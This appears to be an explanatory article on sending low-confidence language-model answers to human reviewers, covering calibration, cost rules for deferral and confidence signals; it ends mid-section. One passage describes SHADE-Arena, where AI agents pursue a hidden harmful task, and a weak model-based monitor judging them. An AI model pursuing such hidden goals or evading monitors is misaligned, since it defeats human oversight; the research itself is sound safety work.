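# Sending uncertain AI answers to human reviewers: does it reduce the harm from overconfident language models?

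## Overconfidence and the case for human review

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give wrong answers in the same confident wording as right ones. A common remedy is to give each answer a score that estimates how likely it is to be right. Answers with high scores go straight to the user, and a person checks the rest.

One example shows the appeal of human review. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. Claude answered that they stand for the Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund, a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange. No such fund exists, and the initials of that name are not PGGB. ChatGPT gave a mathematical-sounding term and DeepSeek gave a group-buying scheme, and both were also wrong.

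Suppose a brokerage has connected such a model to a tool that fills in client records, and nobody checks the entries. The fund goes into the record. Someone who opens the record a month later sees a full name, a fund type and an exchange. People take this sort of detail as proof that somebody looked it up, so they have little reason to check again.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is a numerical estimate of how likely a model's answer is to be right. Developers can get one by asking the model for a percentage, by reading the probabilities it assigns to its own words, or by asking it the same question many times and counting how often it gives the same answer.

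A confidence score can be judged on two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. A score is well calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers scored 80% are right. Overconfidence is a form of miscalibration in which scores are on average higher than the share of answers that are right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

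Two other formulas recur in this field. Write $p_i$ for the score of answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the two:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by score, takes the gap between average score $\bar p_b$ and accuracy $\bar y_b$ in each bin, and weights each gap by the number of answers $n_b$ in the bin:

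$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar p_b - \bar y_b \rvert$$

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the ECE. For example, suppose a model gives six right answers and four wrong ones, scoring every right answer 0.95 and every wrong one 0.85. Each right answer adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds 0.85² = 0.7225, so the Brier score is (6 × 0.0025 + 4 × 0.7225) / 10, or about 0.29. If the ECE is calculated with ten bins of equal width, the top bin holds the six right answers, with a gap of 0.05, and the next bin holds the four wrong ones, with a gap of 0.85. The ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. This model is badly overconfident, with an average score of 0.91 and an accuracy of 0.60. But its ranking is perfect, because the right answer has the higher score in all 24 pairings of a right answer with a wrong one.

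In the reverse case, the same ten answers each get a score of 0.60. This matches their accuracy exactly but doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use this example in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* to separate the two properties.

| Ten answers, six right | 0.95 if right, 0.85 if wrong | 0.60 for every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average score minus accuracy | +0.31 | 0 |
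| ECE | 0.37 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| AUROC | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Errors caught if a person checks the four lowest-scored answers | 4 | 1.6 on average |

Anyone choosing between these two by ECE or Brier score would pick the right-hand column, but it gives every answer the same score, so no cut-off can separate the answers a person should check from the rest. An operator who took the left-hand scores literally and released everything above 0.80 would release all four errors, but could fix this by checking a sample of answers and raising the cut-off to 0.90.

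ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. With five bins instead of ten, all the answers in the left-hand column fall into one bin and the ECE drops to 0.31, though the model is the same.

### How overconfident current models are

A real example from mathematics is close to the left-hand column. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve, state a probability for each, and then try to resolve them. On the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, the average stated probability was 61.7%, but the model resolved only nine (10.3%). The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 obtained by assigning 50% to every conjecture.

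The stated probabilities were far too high, but their order was informative, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model resolved four of the 17 conjectures with a stated probability of 75% or more, and five of the other 70. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only nine successes, some of them on linked problems. Forecasting success on a problem is also a different task from scoring a finished answer.

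The gaps between confidence and accuracy are smaller in office work. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked the flagship models of six laboratories 41 questions about synthetic finance and insurance documents, three times each. With only the relevant documents in the folder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence score of 90 or above, averaging 98.5, but only 82.9% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was almost exactly calibrated on the answers it scored at 90 or above, which had an average score of 94.5 and were right 94.8% of the time. When Sánchez mixed the relevant documents with irrelevant ones, Fable 5's accuracy on answers in that range fell to 88.9%, with an average score of 93.5.

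In that harder condition, 72% of the six models' wrong answers had a score of 80 or more. This figure depends on an automatic grader that rejected some correct answers for their format, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". Sánchez's provisional regrading lowered the share to about 50%. The same grading errors probably inflate the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 somewhat older models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, varied widely. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 they would have earned by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last at 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Claude Opus 4.6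 was underconfident on all four types of question in the test.

An average calibration error over all confidence scores can hide how reliable the high scores are, which matters to an operator who plans to release high-scoring answers without review. In the proof-completion tasks of *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 had the same expected calibration error (ECE), 0.12. At the highest confidence level, however, the calibration error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. An operator who released only the most confident answers would see about as many errors as the scores implied with GPT-5.2, but noticeably more with Gemini 3.1.

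### Why training produces overconfidence

Models are overconfident partly because of how developers test them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so developers who select models by these scores favour models that guess. If a wrong answer lost $L$ points, guessing would raise the average score only when $p$ exceeded $L/(1+L)$, which is 75% for a three-point penalty. Kalai and colleagues surveyed popular benchmarks and found that the vast majority give no more credit for abstaining than for a wrong answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher than its GPT-5-mini under this rule, although o4-mini gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini, which often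 abstains, makes far fewer errors.

That explains why models answer when they should abstain, but their assured tone also comes from human ratings. After the initial training on text, developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and then adjust the language model to score well on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatically certain ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the human ratings used to train such models, raters also marked down doubt, though they did not favour emphatic certainty.

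The bias extends to numerical confidence scores. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that when identical responses had different confidence scores attached, reward models consistently favoured the one with the higher score, whether the response was good or bad. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models, including the leader of a standard ranking. All five scored a blunt wrong answer above a hedged one. Their accuracy in picking the correct answer fell by 22.6% on average when that answer opened with an admission of doubt.

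*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after the later training to measure its overall effect. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on average, but expected calibration error (ECE) also rose, by 0.13. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.38. The chat format made calibration slightly worse. Models were also more confident in answers presented as their own. When the researchers moved an identical answer from the model's turn to the user's, the model's confidence in it dropped by 16 to 27 points on average, depending on how they asked.

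Removing human raters from training does not prevent overconfidence. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, now a standard way to improve reasoning, also leaves models excessively confident when they are wrong.

### What users make of the answers

A model's overconfidence causes harm when people believe its answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how readily they do. The researchers recruited 301 people in the United States and showed each of them 40 questions with a model's answer and, in most conditions, its explanation. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from school to professional level, and GPT-4o answered short trivia questions. Participants estimated the probability that each answer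 was right without seeing the model's own confidence, which the researchers computed from the model's internal probabilities.

The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 for the two multiple-choice models and 0.78 for GPT-4o. People reading the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than chance, and on the multiple-choice questions they mostly erred by trusting the answers too much. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right from wrong. The models are old. The researchers also chose questions spread evenly across confidence levels, so the answers were wrong more often than in everyday use, which probably exaggerates the overtrust. This choice of questions explains less of the gap in AUROC, since people and models were scored on the same questions.

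A second experiment varied the wording. "I am not sure" lowered participants' confidence and "I am sure" raised it. When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates improved in both calibration and discrimination, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions, so knowing that an answer was doubtful did not necessarily help them find a better one.

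### Selective review and its four premises

Selective review uses the score directly, so nobody has to infer doubt from an answer's wording. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built one such system at Google DeepMind, described in *Human-AI Complementarity*, to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models are factually accurate.

To rate a sentence, the model searches the web and gathers evidence. The system runs the model 50 times, takes the most common rating, and uses the share of runs that agree with it as the confidence score, a method known as self-consistency. Disagreement between runs can be a sign that an answer is unreliable, even if it sounds confident. In an example from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a chatbot asked for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation confidently gave three different titles, all wrong.

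The operator then sets a threshold $t$. The system accepts an answer if its score is at least $t$ and routes it to a reviewer if the score is lower, so raising $t$ sends more work to reviewers. *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (Chuang, Sarma and colleagues, 2025) states this rule formally for a system that passes hard questions to a larger model, and the rule applies unchanged to human review. Jain and colleagues set $t$ at 0.62, which left 280 of their 1,918 sentences for people to judge. These are the routed answers, and the other 1,638, which go out without human review, are the accepted answers. Several human raters judged each routed sentence, and their majority vote was the final decision. In other systems, a single reviewer sees the model's answer and confirms or corrects it.

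A wrong answer that scores above the threshold is a confident error, and no reviewer sees it. The operator does not learn of it either, because reviewers check only the answers they receive. Statisticians call this situation selective labels.

The combination was more accurate than the model or the people alone, a result known as complementarity. Jain and colleagues credit a fairly well-calibrated score and the fact that human accuracy fell less than the model's on low-scoring sentences. Neither comes with the design. The general case for selective review rests on four premises, and a given deployment has to satisfy all of them:

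1. Low scores mark the errors. If the score ranks no better than chance, reviewers get a random sample of the model's work. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUROC values for factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85, well above chance and well short of perfect.

2. Few serious errors score high. This can fail even where the first premise holds. A score may catch most mistakes and miss the handful that would cost a patient or a client dearly, and human review does nothing about those.

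3. Reviewers beat the model on the routed answers. It is not enough for them to be good on average, because the questions that defeat a model are often hard for people as well. Reviewers may also show overreliance, accepting a wrong model answer that they would have got right unaided.

4. The gain exceeds the cost. Imperfect ranking means that reviewers spend much of their time on answers that were already right. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the correct answers. Under selective review those answers are not lost, but somebody has to read every one of them.

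## When handing an answer to a person pays

Every review costs money but helps only when the reviewer corrects a wrong answer from the model. An operator can decide whether to send an answer for review by comparing the expected cost of releasing it unreviewed with the expected cost of reviewing it.

### The rule for a single answer

Let $C$ be the price of one review and $E$ the cost of releasing a wrong answer. For a given kind of answer, let $e_M$ be the probability that the model is wrong and $e_H$ the probability that the answer is still wrong after review. Releasing it costs $e_M E$ on average, and reviewing it costs $C + e_H E$. Review is therefore cheaper when

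$$e_M - e_H > \frac{C}{E}$$

A perfect reviewer has $e_H = 0$, so an answer should be reviewed when $e_M > C/E$, meaning that the model's chance of error exceeds the price of a review divided by the cost of an error. This is Chow's reject rule, from C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which derived the best trade-off between errors and rejections. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derived the rule for reviewers who also make mistakes. If reviews are free, each case should go to the model or the reviewer, whichever is more likely to be right. If each review has a price, the reviewer's chance of error must be lower than the model's by more than $C/E$ to justify a review.

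Suppose a review costs $2 and an error costs $20, so the ratio is 10%. The table applies the rule to three kinds of answer.

| Kind of answer | Model error | Reviewer error | Cost if released (dollars) | Cost if reviewed (dollars) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for both | 30% | 25% | 6.00 | 7.00 | Release |
| Hard for the model only | 30% | 5% | 6.00 | 3.00 | Review |
| Fairly easy for the model, very easy for the reviewer | 12% | 1% | 2.40 | 2.20 | Review |

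In the first row, the model is only 70% sure, but the reviewer is just five percentage points more likely to be right. An error costs $20, so a review saves $1 on average, which is less than the review costs. In the third row, the model is 88% sure, and a review is still worth its cost. No single confidence threshold can get both rows right, because any threshold that sends the 88% answer to a reviewer also sends the 70% one.

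A higher cost of error can reverse the decision. The first answer becomes worth reviewing once an error costs more than 40 dollars, so an operator needs a different threshold for each level of harm that a wrong answer could cause.

Chow's rule also depends on the probabilities being right, at least near the cut-off. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a ratio of 0.2, for instance, it makes no difference whether the model's chance of being right is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above the cut-off of 0.8. But an overconfident score can put an answer on the wrong side of the cut-off, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. At the prices above, an operator who read GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in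 Sánchez's office-document test as probabilities would review nothing, because none was below 90. If the grader was right that 17% of the answers were wrong, errors would cost about 3.40 dollars per answer, when a perfect reviewer could have prevented them for 2 dollars per answer.

### What the whole system gains

The same comparison gives the accuracy gain of any selective review system. The accepted answers are the same with or without reviewers, so only the routed answers can change the total. If the system routes a share $q$ of all answers, and reviewers and model have accuracies $a_H$ and $a_M$ on those routed answers, then

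$$\text{gain over the model alone} = q\,(a_H - a_M)$$

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, the model gets 850 right. The operator sends the 200 with the lowest confidence scores to human reviewers. The model got 110 of these right (55%), and the reviewers get 140 right (70%). The gain is the share of answers sent to reviewers times the difference in accuracy, or 0.2 × 15 = 3 percentage points, which raises overall accuracy from 85% to 88%.

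Sending reviewers only a small share of answers limits the gain in accuracy, however good the reviewers are. The Google DeepMind system described earlier sent 14.6% of its sentences to its raters. If the raters had been 20 percentage points more accurate than the model on those sentences, overall accuracy would have risen by only 2.9 points.

In the example, the 200 reviews cost 400 dollars and prevent 30 errors worth 600, for a net saving of 200 dollars. But some of those reviews may cost more than they save. Suppose 28 of the 30 prevented errors come from one half of the routed answers and two from the other. Reviewing the second half costs 200 dollars and saves 40. Not reviewing that half would raise the net saving to 360 dollars, although accuracy would be slightly lower.

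Complementarity means that the model and people together do better than either would alone. The combination's gain over people alone is the share of answers the system accepts without review, multiplied by the model's lead over people on those answers. The model therefore has to be better than people on the answers the system accepts, and people have to be better than the model on the answers it sends to them.

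How much any router could gain depends on how often the two make different mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call the share of cases where the human is right and the model wrong the opportunity, and the share where the human is wrong and the model right the risk. Suppose the reviewers would get 800 of the 1,000 answers right if they judged them all:

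| 1,000 answers | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 720 | 130 (risk) |
| Model wrong | 80 (opportunity) | 70 |

An ideal router would pick the right answer whenever the model or the reviewer had it, so it would fail only on the 70 answers that both got wrong. Its accuracy would be 93%, eight points above the model's and 13 above the reviewers'. The gain over the better of the two is always the smaller of opportunity and risk. A real router could reach this ceiling only by luck, because there would be no other way to pick the right answer every time.

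The threshold in the example gained three of the eight points. Reviewers corrected 50 of the model's errors and replaced 20 of its right answers with wrong ones. They could have corrected 30 more, but those scored above the threshold, so the reviewers never saw them. Sending reviewers 200 answers at random would have lowered accuracy by one point on average, because these reviewers are less accurate than the model overall.

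The ceiling depends on how much the model's and reviewers' errors overlap, as well as on their accuracies. A model that is right 85% of the time and reviewers who are right 80% of the time could both be right on 800 of 1,000 questions and both wrong on 150, with only the model right on the other 50. Reviewers would then correct none of the model's errors, so the opportunity would be zero and no router could improve on the model. In their tests, Shi and colleagues found plenty of opportunity, but the routers they tested captured little of it.

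### Selective prediction

Operators often cannot say what an error costs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that has to decide when to disengage. Their approach, selective prediction, replaces the two prices with a limit on the error rate. The share of cases that the model answers is its coverage, and the error rate among them is its selective risk. The objective is

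$$\text{maximise coverage, subject to selective risk} \le r^*$$

where $r^*$ is the highest error rate the operator will tolerate. An operator with a fixed number of reviewers can turn the problem round, fixing the coverage and minimising the error rate. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) covers both versions.

To set the threshold, Geifman and El-Yaniv take a sample of cases with known answers, sort them by confidence score and search for the threshold that accepts the most cases while keeping the error rate within the limit. A lucky sample could make the model look better than it is, so they check a statistical upper bound on the true error rate against the limit, rather than the sample's error rate. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a network that was 93.5% accurate. They used about 5,000 labelled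 images to set the threshold, required 99.9% certainty that the limit would hold, and checked the results on about 5,000 others.

| Limit on the error rate | Share answered | Error rate among the answered |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |

Tightening the limit from 5% to 1% raised the share left unanswered from 4% to 21%. Under selective review, reviewers would have to handle those cases.

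The trade-off can be much worse for a language model. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested small models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. At an error rate of 10%, Qwen-7B could answer only 0.9% of the questions when its answers were scored by the average probability of their words, but 46.3% when the score came from the model's own check of its answers.

Because the threshold comes from the labelled sample, overconfidence does no harm here as long as the ranking is good. The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the sample, so a threshold set on last year's questions is not guaranteed to work on this year's.

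Selective prediction does not account for what happens to the cases the model leaves unanswered. This is reasonable if the system replies "I don't know", but under selective review a person has to decide those cases and may get them wrong.

### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed including the reviewer's mistakes in the objective, an approach they named learning to defer. They started from rejection learning, the version of selective prediction that charges a fixed price $\gamma$ for each case the model passes on. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the system routes case $i$ and 0 if it accepts the model's answer, and let $\ell_M$ and $\ell_H$ be the losses from the model's and the reviewer's answers. The two objectives to minimise are

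$$\text{rejection:}\quad \sum_i \big[(1-s_i)\,\ell_M(i) + s_i\,\gamma\big]$$

$$\text{deferral:}\quad \sum_i \big[(1-s_i)\,\ell_M(i) + s_i\,(\ell_H(i)+\gamma)\big]$$

If an error counts as a loss of 1 and $\gamma = C/E$, the first objective gives Chow's rule and the second gives the rule for fallible reviewers. Madras and colleagues proved that the two objectives coincide when the reviewer's loss is the same on every case, as it is for a reviewer who is never wrong.

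In their example, a model that screens for skin cancer is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Suppose it is wrong on 40% of them, its highest error rate for any kind of case, and the doctor is wrong on 45%. Selective prediction sends these cases to the doctor first, because the model is least sure of them. Learning to defer would keep them with the model even if the review were free, because the doctor would make more mistakes. Neither the model nor the doctor is good at these cases, so a clinic would do better to find a third option, such as a biopsy.

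Madras and colleagues trained the model and the routing rule together, and Mozannar and Sontag found a way to do this with a guarantee. They add one output, "defer", to a classifier that already has one output per possible label. Each training example pushes up the output for the correct label, and also pushes up "defer" if the human labelled that example correctly:

$$-\log p(\text{correct label}) - \mathbb{1}[\text{human correct}]\,\log p(\text{defer})$$

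Mozannar and Sontag proved that a model that fully minimises this loss defers exactly when the human is more likely than the model to be right. Joint training also lets a small model specialise in the cases that people find hard.

In one test, they simulated a typical human annotator by drawing from real people's labels for CIFAR-10 images. The annotator alone was 95.2% accurate. The jointly trained system reached 96.3% while sending about half the images to the annotator. A simpler system, which estimated the model's and the annotator's reliability separately and chose whichever estimate was higher, reached 95.1%, no better than the annotator alone. In another test, on offensive tweets, the two systems performed about equally well.

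A rule that minimises total errors can still distribute them unfairly. In the test on tweets, the classifier's rate of wrongly flagging posts was 23 percentage points higher for African-American English than for other posts. For a simulated reviewer, the gap was three points. Combining the two by comparing their confidence widened the gap to 45 points.

### What learning to defer requires

To estimate the reviewer's error rate, standard training methods need cases that have both the right answer and a human's independent answer. Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge that collecting human answers for a whole dataset may be prohibitively expensive. In their CIFAR-10 test, only some of the images had human labels, so they trained a second model to predict where people err and used its predictions for the rest.

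Even the simple rule at the start of this section needs a lot of data. With 100 cases of one kind and error rates of 30% for the model and 25% for the reviewer, the estimated difference has a standard error of about six points if their errors are independent. That is too large to tell whether the reviewer's true advantage is above or below ten points.

Individual reviewers are even harder to model. Raman and Yee (2021), in *Improving Learning-to-Defer Algorithms Through Fine-Tuning*, adapted a general model of human errors to 11 real annotators, using about 100 images from each. The adaptation worked for simulated people with simple strengths but did not consistently improve results for the real annotators.

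The rule also holds only while reviewers' accuracy is stable. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. An 11-point drop in accuracy is larger than the ten-point margin required in the two-dollar example, so a case worth routing to a reviewer in the early morning may not be worth routing by late morning.

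Mou and colleagues tested a routing rule that lets the reviewer's error rate vary with time and with the reviewer's recent record. On simulated reviewers whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators, it raised system accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 points over a rule that ignored time. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' actual answers, but the smallest was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Most of the benefit came from learning how error rates usually change during a session. The recent record helped more when a reviewer departed from that pattern. However, the system gets results only for the cases it routes to a reviewer, so if it stops routing to a tired reviewer, it cannot detect that the reviewer has recovered.

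### Applying the rule to language models

Joint training is rarely possible with a leading language model, because most operators reach these models only through a provider's interface and cannot add a "defer" output or change the training loss. The method also assumes a fixed list of labels, while a language model writes free text. In *GATEKEEPER*, Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025) trained language models to be less confident when wrong, but they used small open models whose weights they could change. Their system also passes hard questions to a larger model, which they assume makes few mistakes that the smaller one avoids. An operator cannot assume the same of human reviewers.

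The alternative is to leave the model as it is and learn only the routing rule. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) describes this two-stage approach as a way to handle models that are available only in finished form. Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Query Allocation in Extractive QA with LLMs*, applied a version of it to questions whose answers are passages in a given text. As in the cost rule, they assign each expert a weighted penalty for errors plus a fixed penalty for being consulted. Their mathematics allows for human experts, but their experiments route questions only between models.

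*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) addresses handing answers to human experts. Its method keeps the language model fixed, learns the model's accuracy from feedback during deployment, and accounts for experts' queues of work. Shi and colleagues trained a router on records pairing human correctness with that of Qwen 3.5 9B, an open model, but the gains were inconsistent across tasks.

A language model can also decide when to involve a person. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a maze where a model and a person each controlled a figure and only one of the two had to reach the target. On every turn, the model either moved its own figure or gave the move to the person. GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.8 27B always took the opening move themselves when their figure was at least as close to the target as the person's. When the person's figure was closer, they gave the person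 82.5% of the opening moves. Command R, a weaker model that solved only 22% of the mazes alone, did not base its choice on whose figure was closer.

The strong models thus came close to following the rule for fallible reviewers without any training in deferral. But the study had only four human players, all among its authors, and the models could determine from the map who had the shorter route. A model answering a client's question has no comparable information about what its reviewer knows.

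## Which confidence signals find the errors

Selective review needs a score that tends to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Developers compute such scores in seven main ways.

| Signal | What it measures | Access needed | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How probable the model found its own words | Probabilities from the provider, or the model's weights | None |
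| Stated confidence | The percentage the model gives when asked | Text only | A few more words |
| Self-consistency | The share of repeated answers that agree | Text only | Several more runs |
| Semantic entropy | How widely repeated answers spread over different meanings | Text only | Several more runs, plus grouping the answers |
| Probe | Patterns in the model's internal activations | The model's weights | Almost none, once trained on labelled answers |
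| Reasoning length | How much the model writes before answering | A count of the words or tokens | None |
| Trained error predictor | The chance of error, learned from labelled mistakes | Text for a separate predictor, weights for a built-in one | About one more run, once trained |

### Scores from a single answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. The simplest score is the average probability of the tokens in the answer. Kotte (2026), in *UCCI*, uses the gap between the most probable token and the runner-up. If these have probabilities $p_{t,1}$ and $p_{t,2}$ at position $t$ of an answer with $T$ tokens, the uncertainty is

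$$u = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_{t,1} - p_{t,2})$$

A third version, known as P(True), shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true and reads off the probability of "true".

Token probabilities reflect the choice of words as well as the facts. A model that splits its probability between "Paris" and "It is Paris" looks uncertain, though both answers are right. Models that reason at length before answering can instead look too certain, because their reasoning has usually settled on an answer before they write it, so the final tokens have probabilities close to 1 even when the answer is wrong. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports this in a small Qwen model, whose answer probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.36.

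An operator can ask any model to state its confidence as a percentage, but models tend to repeat the same few numbers. Chuang and colleagues found that this clustering limits where the operator can set the threshold for human review. If 40% of answers have a score of exactly 95, no threshold can send only half of those answers to a reviewer.

Shi and colleagues measured models' stated confidence on 1,936 questions that resemble the work of overseeing AI, such as judging whether a household robot should refuse a task. Stated confidence predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of 0.73 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.68 for Gemini 3 Flash. Agreement within a panel of human raters was no better at predicting whether the panel was right, with an AUROC of 0.64.

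### Scores from repeated answers

Self-consistency is easy to compute for multiple-choice questions, though it can be coarse. With five runs on a yes-or-no question, the majority's share can only be 60%, 80% or 100%. Free text is harder, because the same answer can appear in many wordings. Semantic entropy deals with this by first grouping the answers that mean the same thing. If a share $p_c$ of the answers falls in group $c$, the entropy is

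$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

$H$ is zero when every answer has the same meaning and grows as the answers spread across more meanings. Dividing $H$ by its largest possible value and subtracting the result from 1 gives a confidence score. If seven of ten answers agree and the other three all have different meanings, the score is 0.59. If two of those three agree with each other, it is 0.65. Self-consistency is 0.7 in both cases.

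*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared confidence signals using 20 answers from GPT-5-mini to each of 191 questions. Agreement among the answers and their entropy had AUROCs of about 0.69 to 0.73. The model's stated confidence, averaged over the answers in the majority, did better, at 0.79. The questions were apparently those on which the model was least sure, so the figures may differ on ordinary work.

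Repeated sampling cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Shi and colleagues asked Qwen 3.5 9B whether AI agents were behaving suspiciously in transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a test in which agents try to complete a hidden harmful task alongside their assigned one. The model gave the same verdict all five times on 62% of the transcripts, and self-consistency had an AUROC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

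### Scores learned from labelled mistakes

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict whether an answer is right from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Shi and colleagues' probes used the activations at the last token of the answer, halfway through the network of Qwen 3.5 9B. The simplest probe had a Brier score of 0.198, compared with 0.222 for agreement between repeated answers (lower is better). After rescaling, the probe's lead over the best signal computed from the model's output shrank to 0.003 (0.184 against 0.187), which hardly justifies requiring access to the weights.

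A trained error predictor reads the question and the answer and estimates whether the answer is right. Shi and colleagues built one by adding a small trainable part to the same Qwen model and training it on 348 labelled answers. Its AUROC was 0.73, against 0.70 for self-consistency over five runs. That difference is too small to be sure of, but the predictor needed only a fifth of the computing. It relied heavily on the model's written reasoning, without which its AUROC fell by 0.14.

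To estimate how much the signals could still improve, the researchers predicted whether one answer was right from whether four other answers to the same question were right, which is information no operator would have. This gave an AUROC of 0.86. The trained predictor got 63% of the way from chance to that figure, and self-consistency got 55% of the way.

Chuang and colleagues built the predictor into the model. They ran a small model on training questions and added a "confident" marker to its right answers and an "unconfident" marker to its wrong ones. They then trained the model to produce these markers, but not the wrong answers. The confidence score is the probability of the "confident" marker divided by the combined probability of both markers.

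With these scores, Llama 3 8B had to send 39% of the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, to a much larger model to match that model's accuracy. With ordinary token probabilities from a fine-tuned version, it had to send 90%. Yet the token probabilities had the better Brier score, 0.206 against 0.320.

Predictors of this kind work less well on questions unlike their training data. When Chuang and colleagues trained the markers on elementary science questions instead, Llama had to hand off 70% of the MMLU questions rather than 39%. The approach can also reduce accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues trained small models to spread their probability evenly over the possible tokens wherever they were wrong. Giving this goal more weight made the models better at choosing which questions to hand off, but generally made their own answers less accurate.

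Damani and colleagues compared four signals on answers from one model, Qwen2.5-7B after standard reasoning training. The questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from six other datasets not used in the training.

| Signal | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
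| Answer probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Trained error predictor | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

On HotpotQA, the answer probability ranked answers best despite being badly calibrated, while the probe was fairly well calibrated but ranked them barely better than chance. An operator who can review only a fixed share of answers should therefore prefer the answer probability. Unlike Sonnet's, this small model's stated confidence was useless for routing, so a signal has to be tested on the model it will be used with.

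### Rescaling a score

Operators can correct an overconfident score using a sample of answers that they know to be right or wrong. Three methods are common. Temperature scaling converts the score $p$ to log-odds, divides by a number $T$ and converts back:

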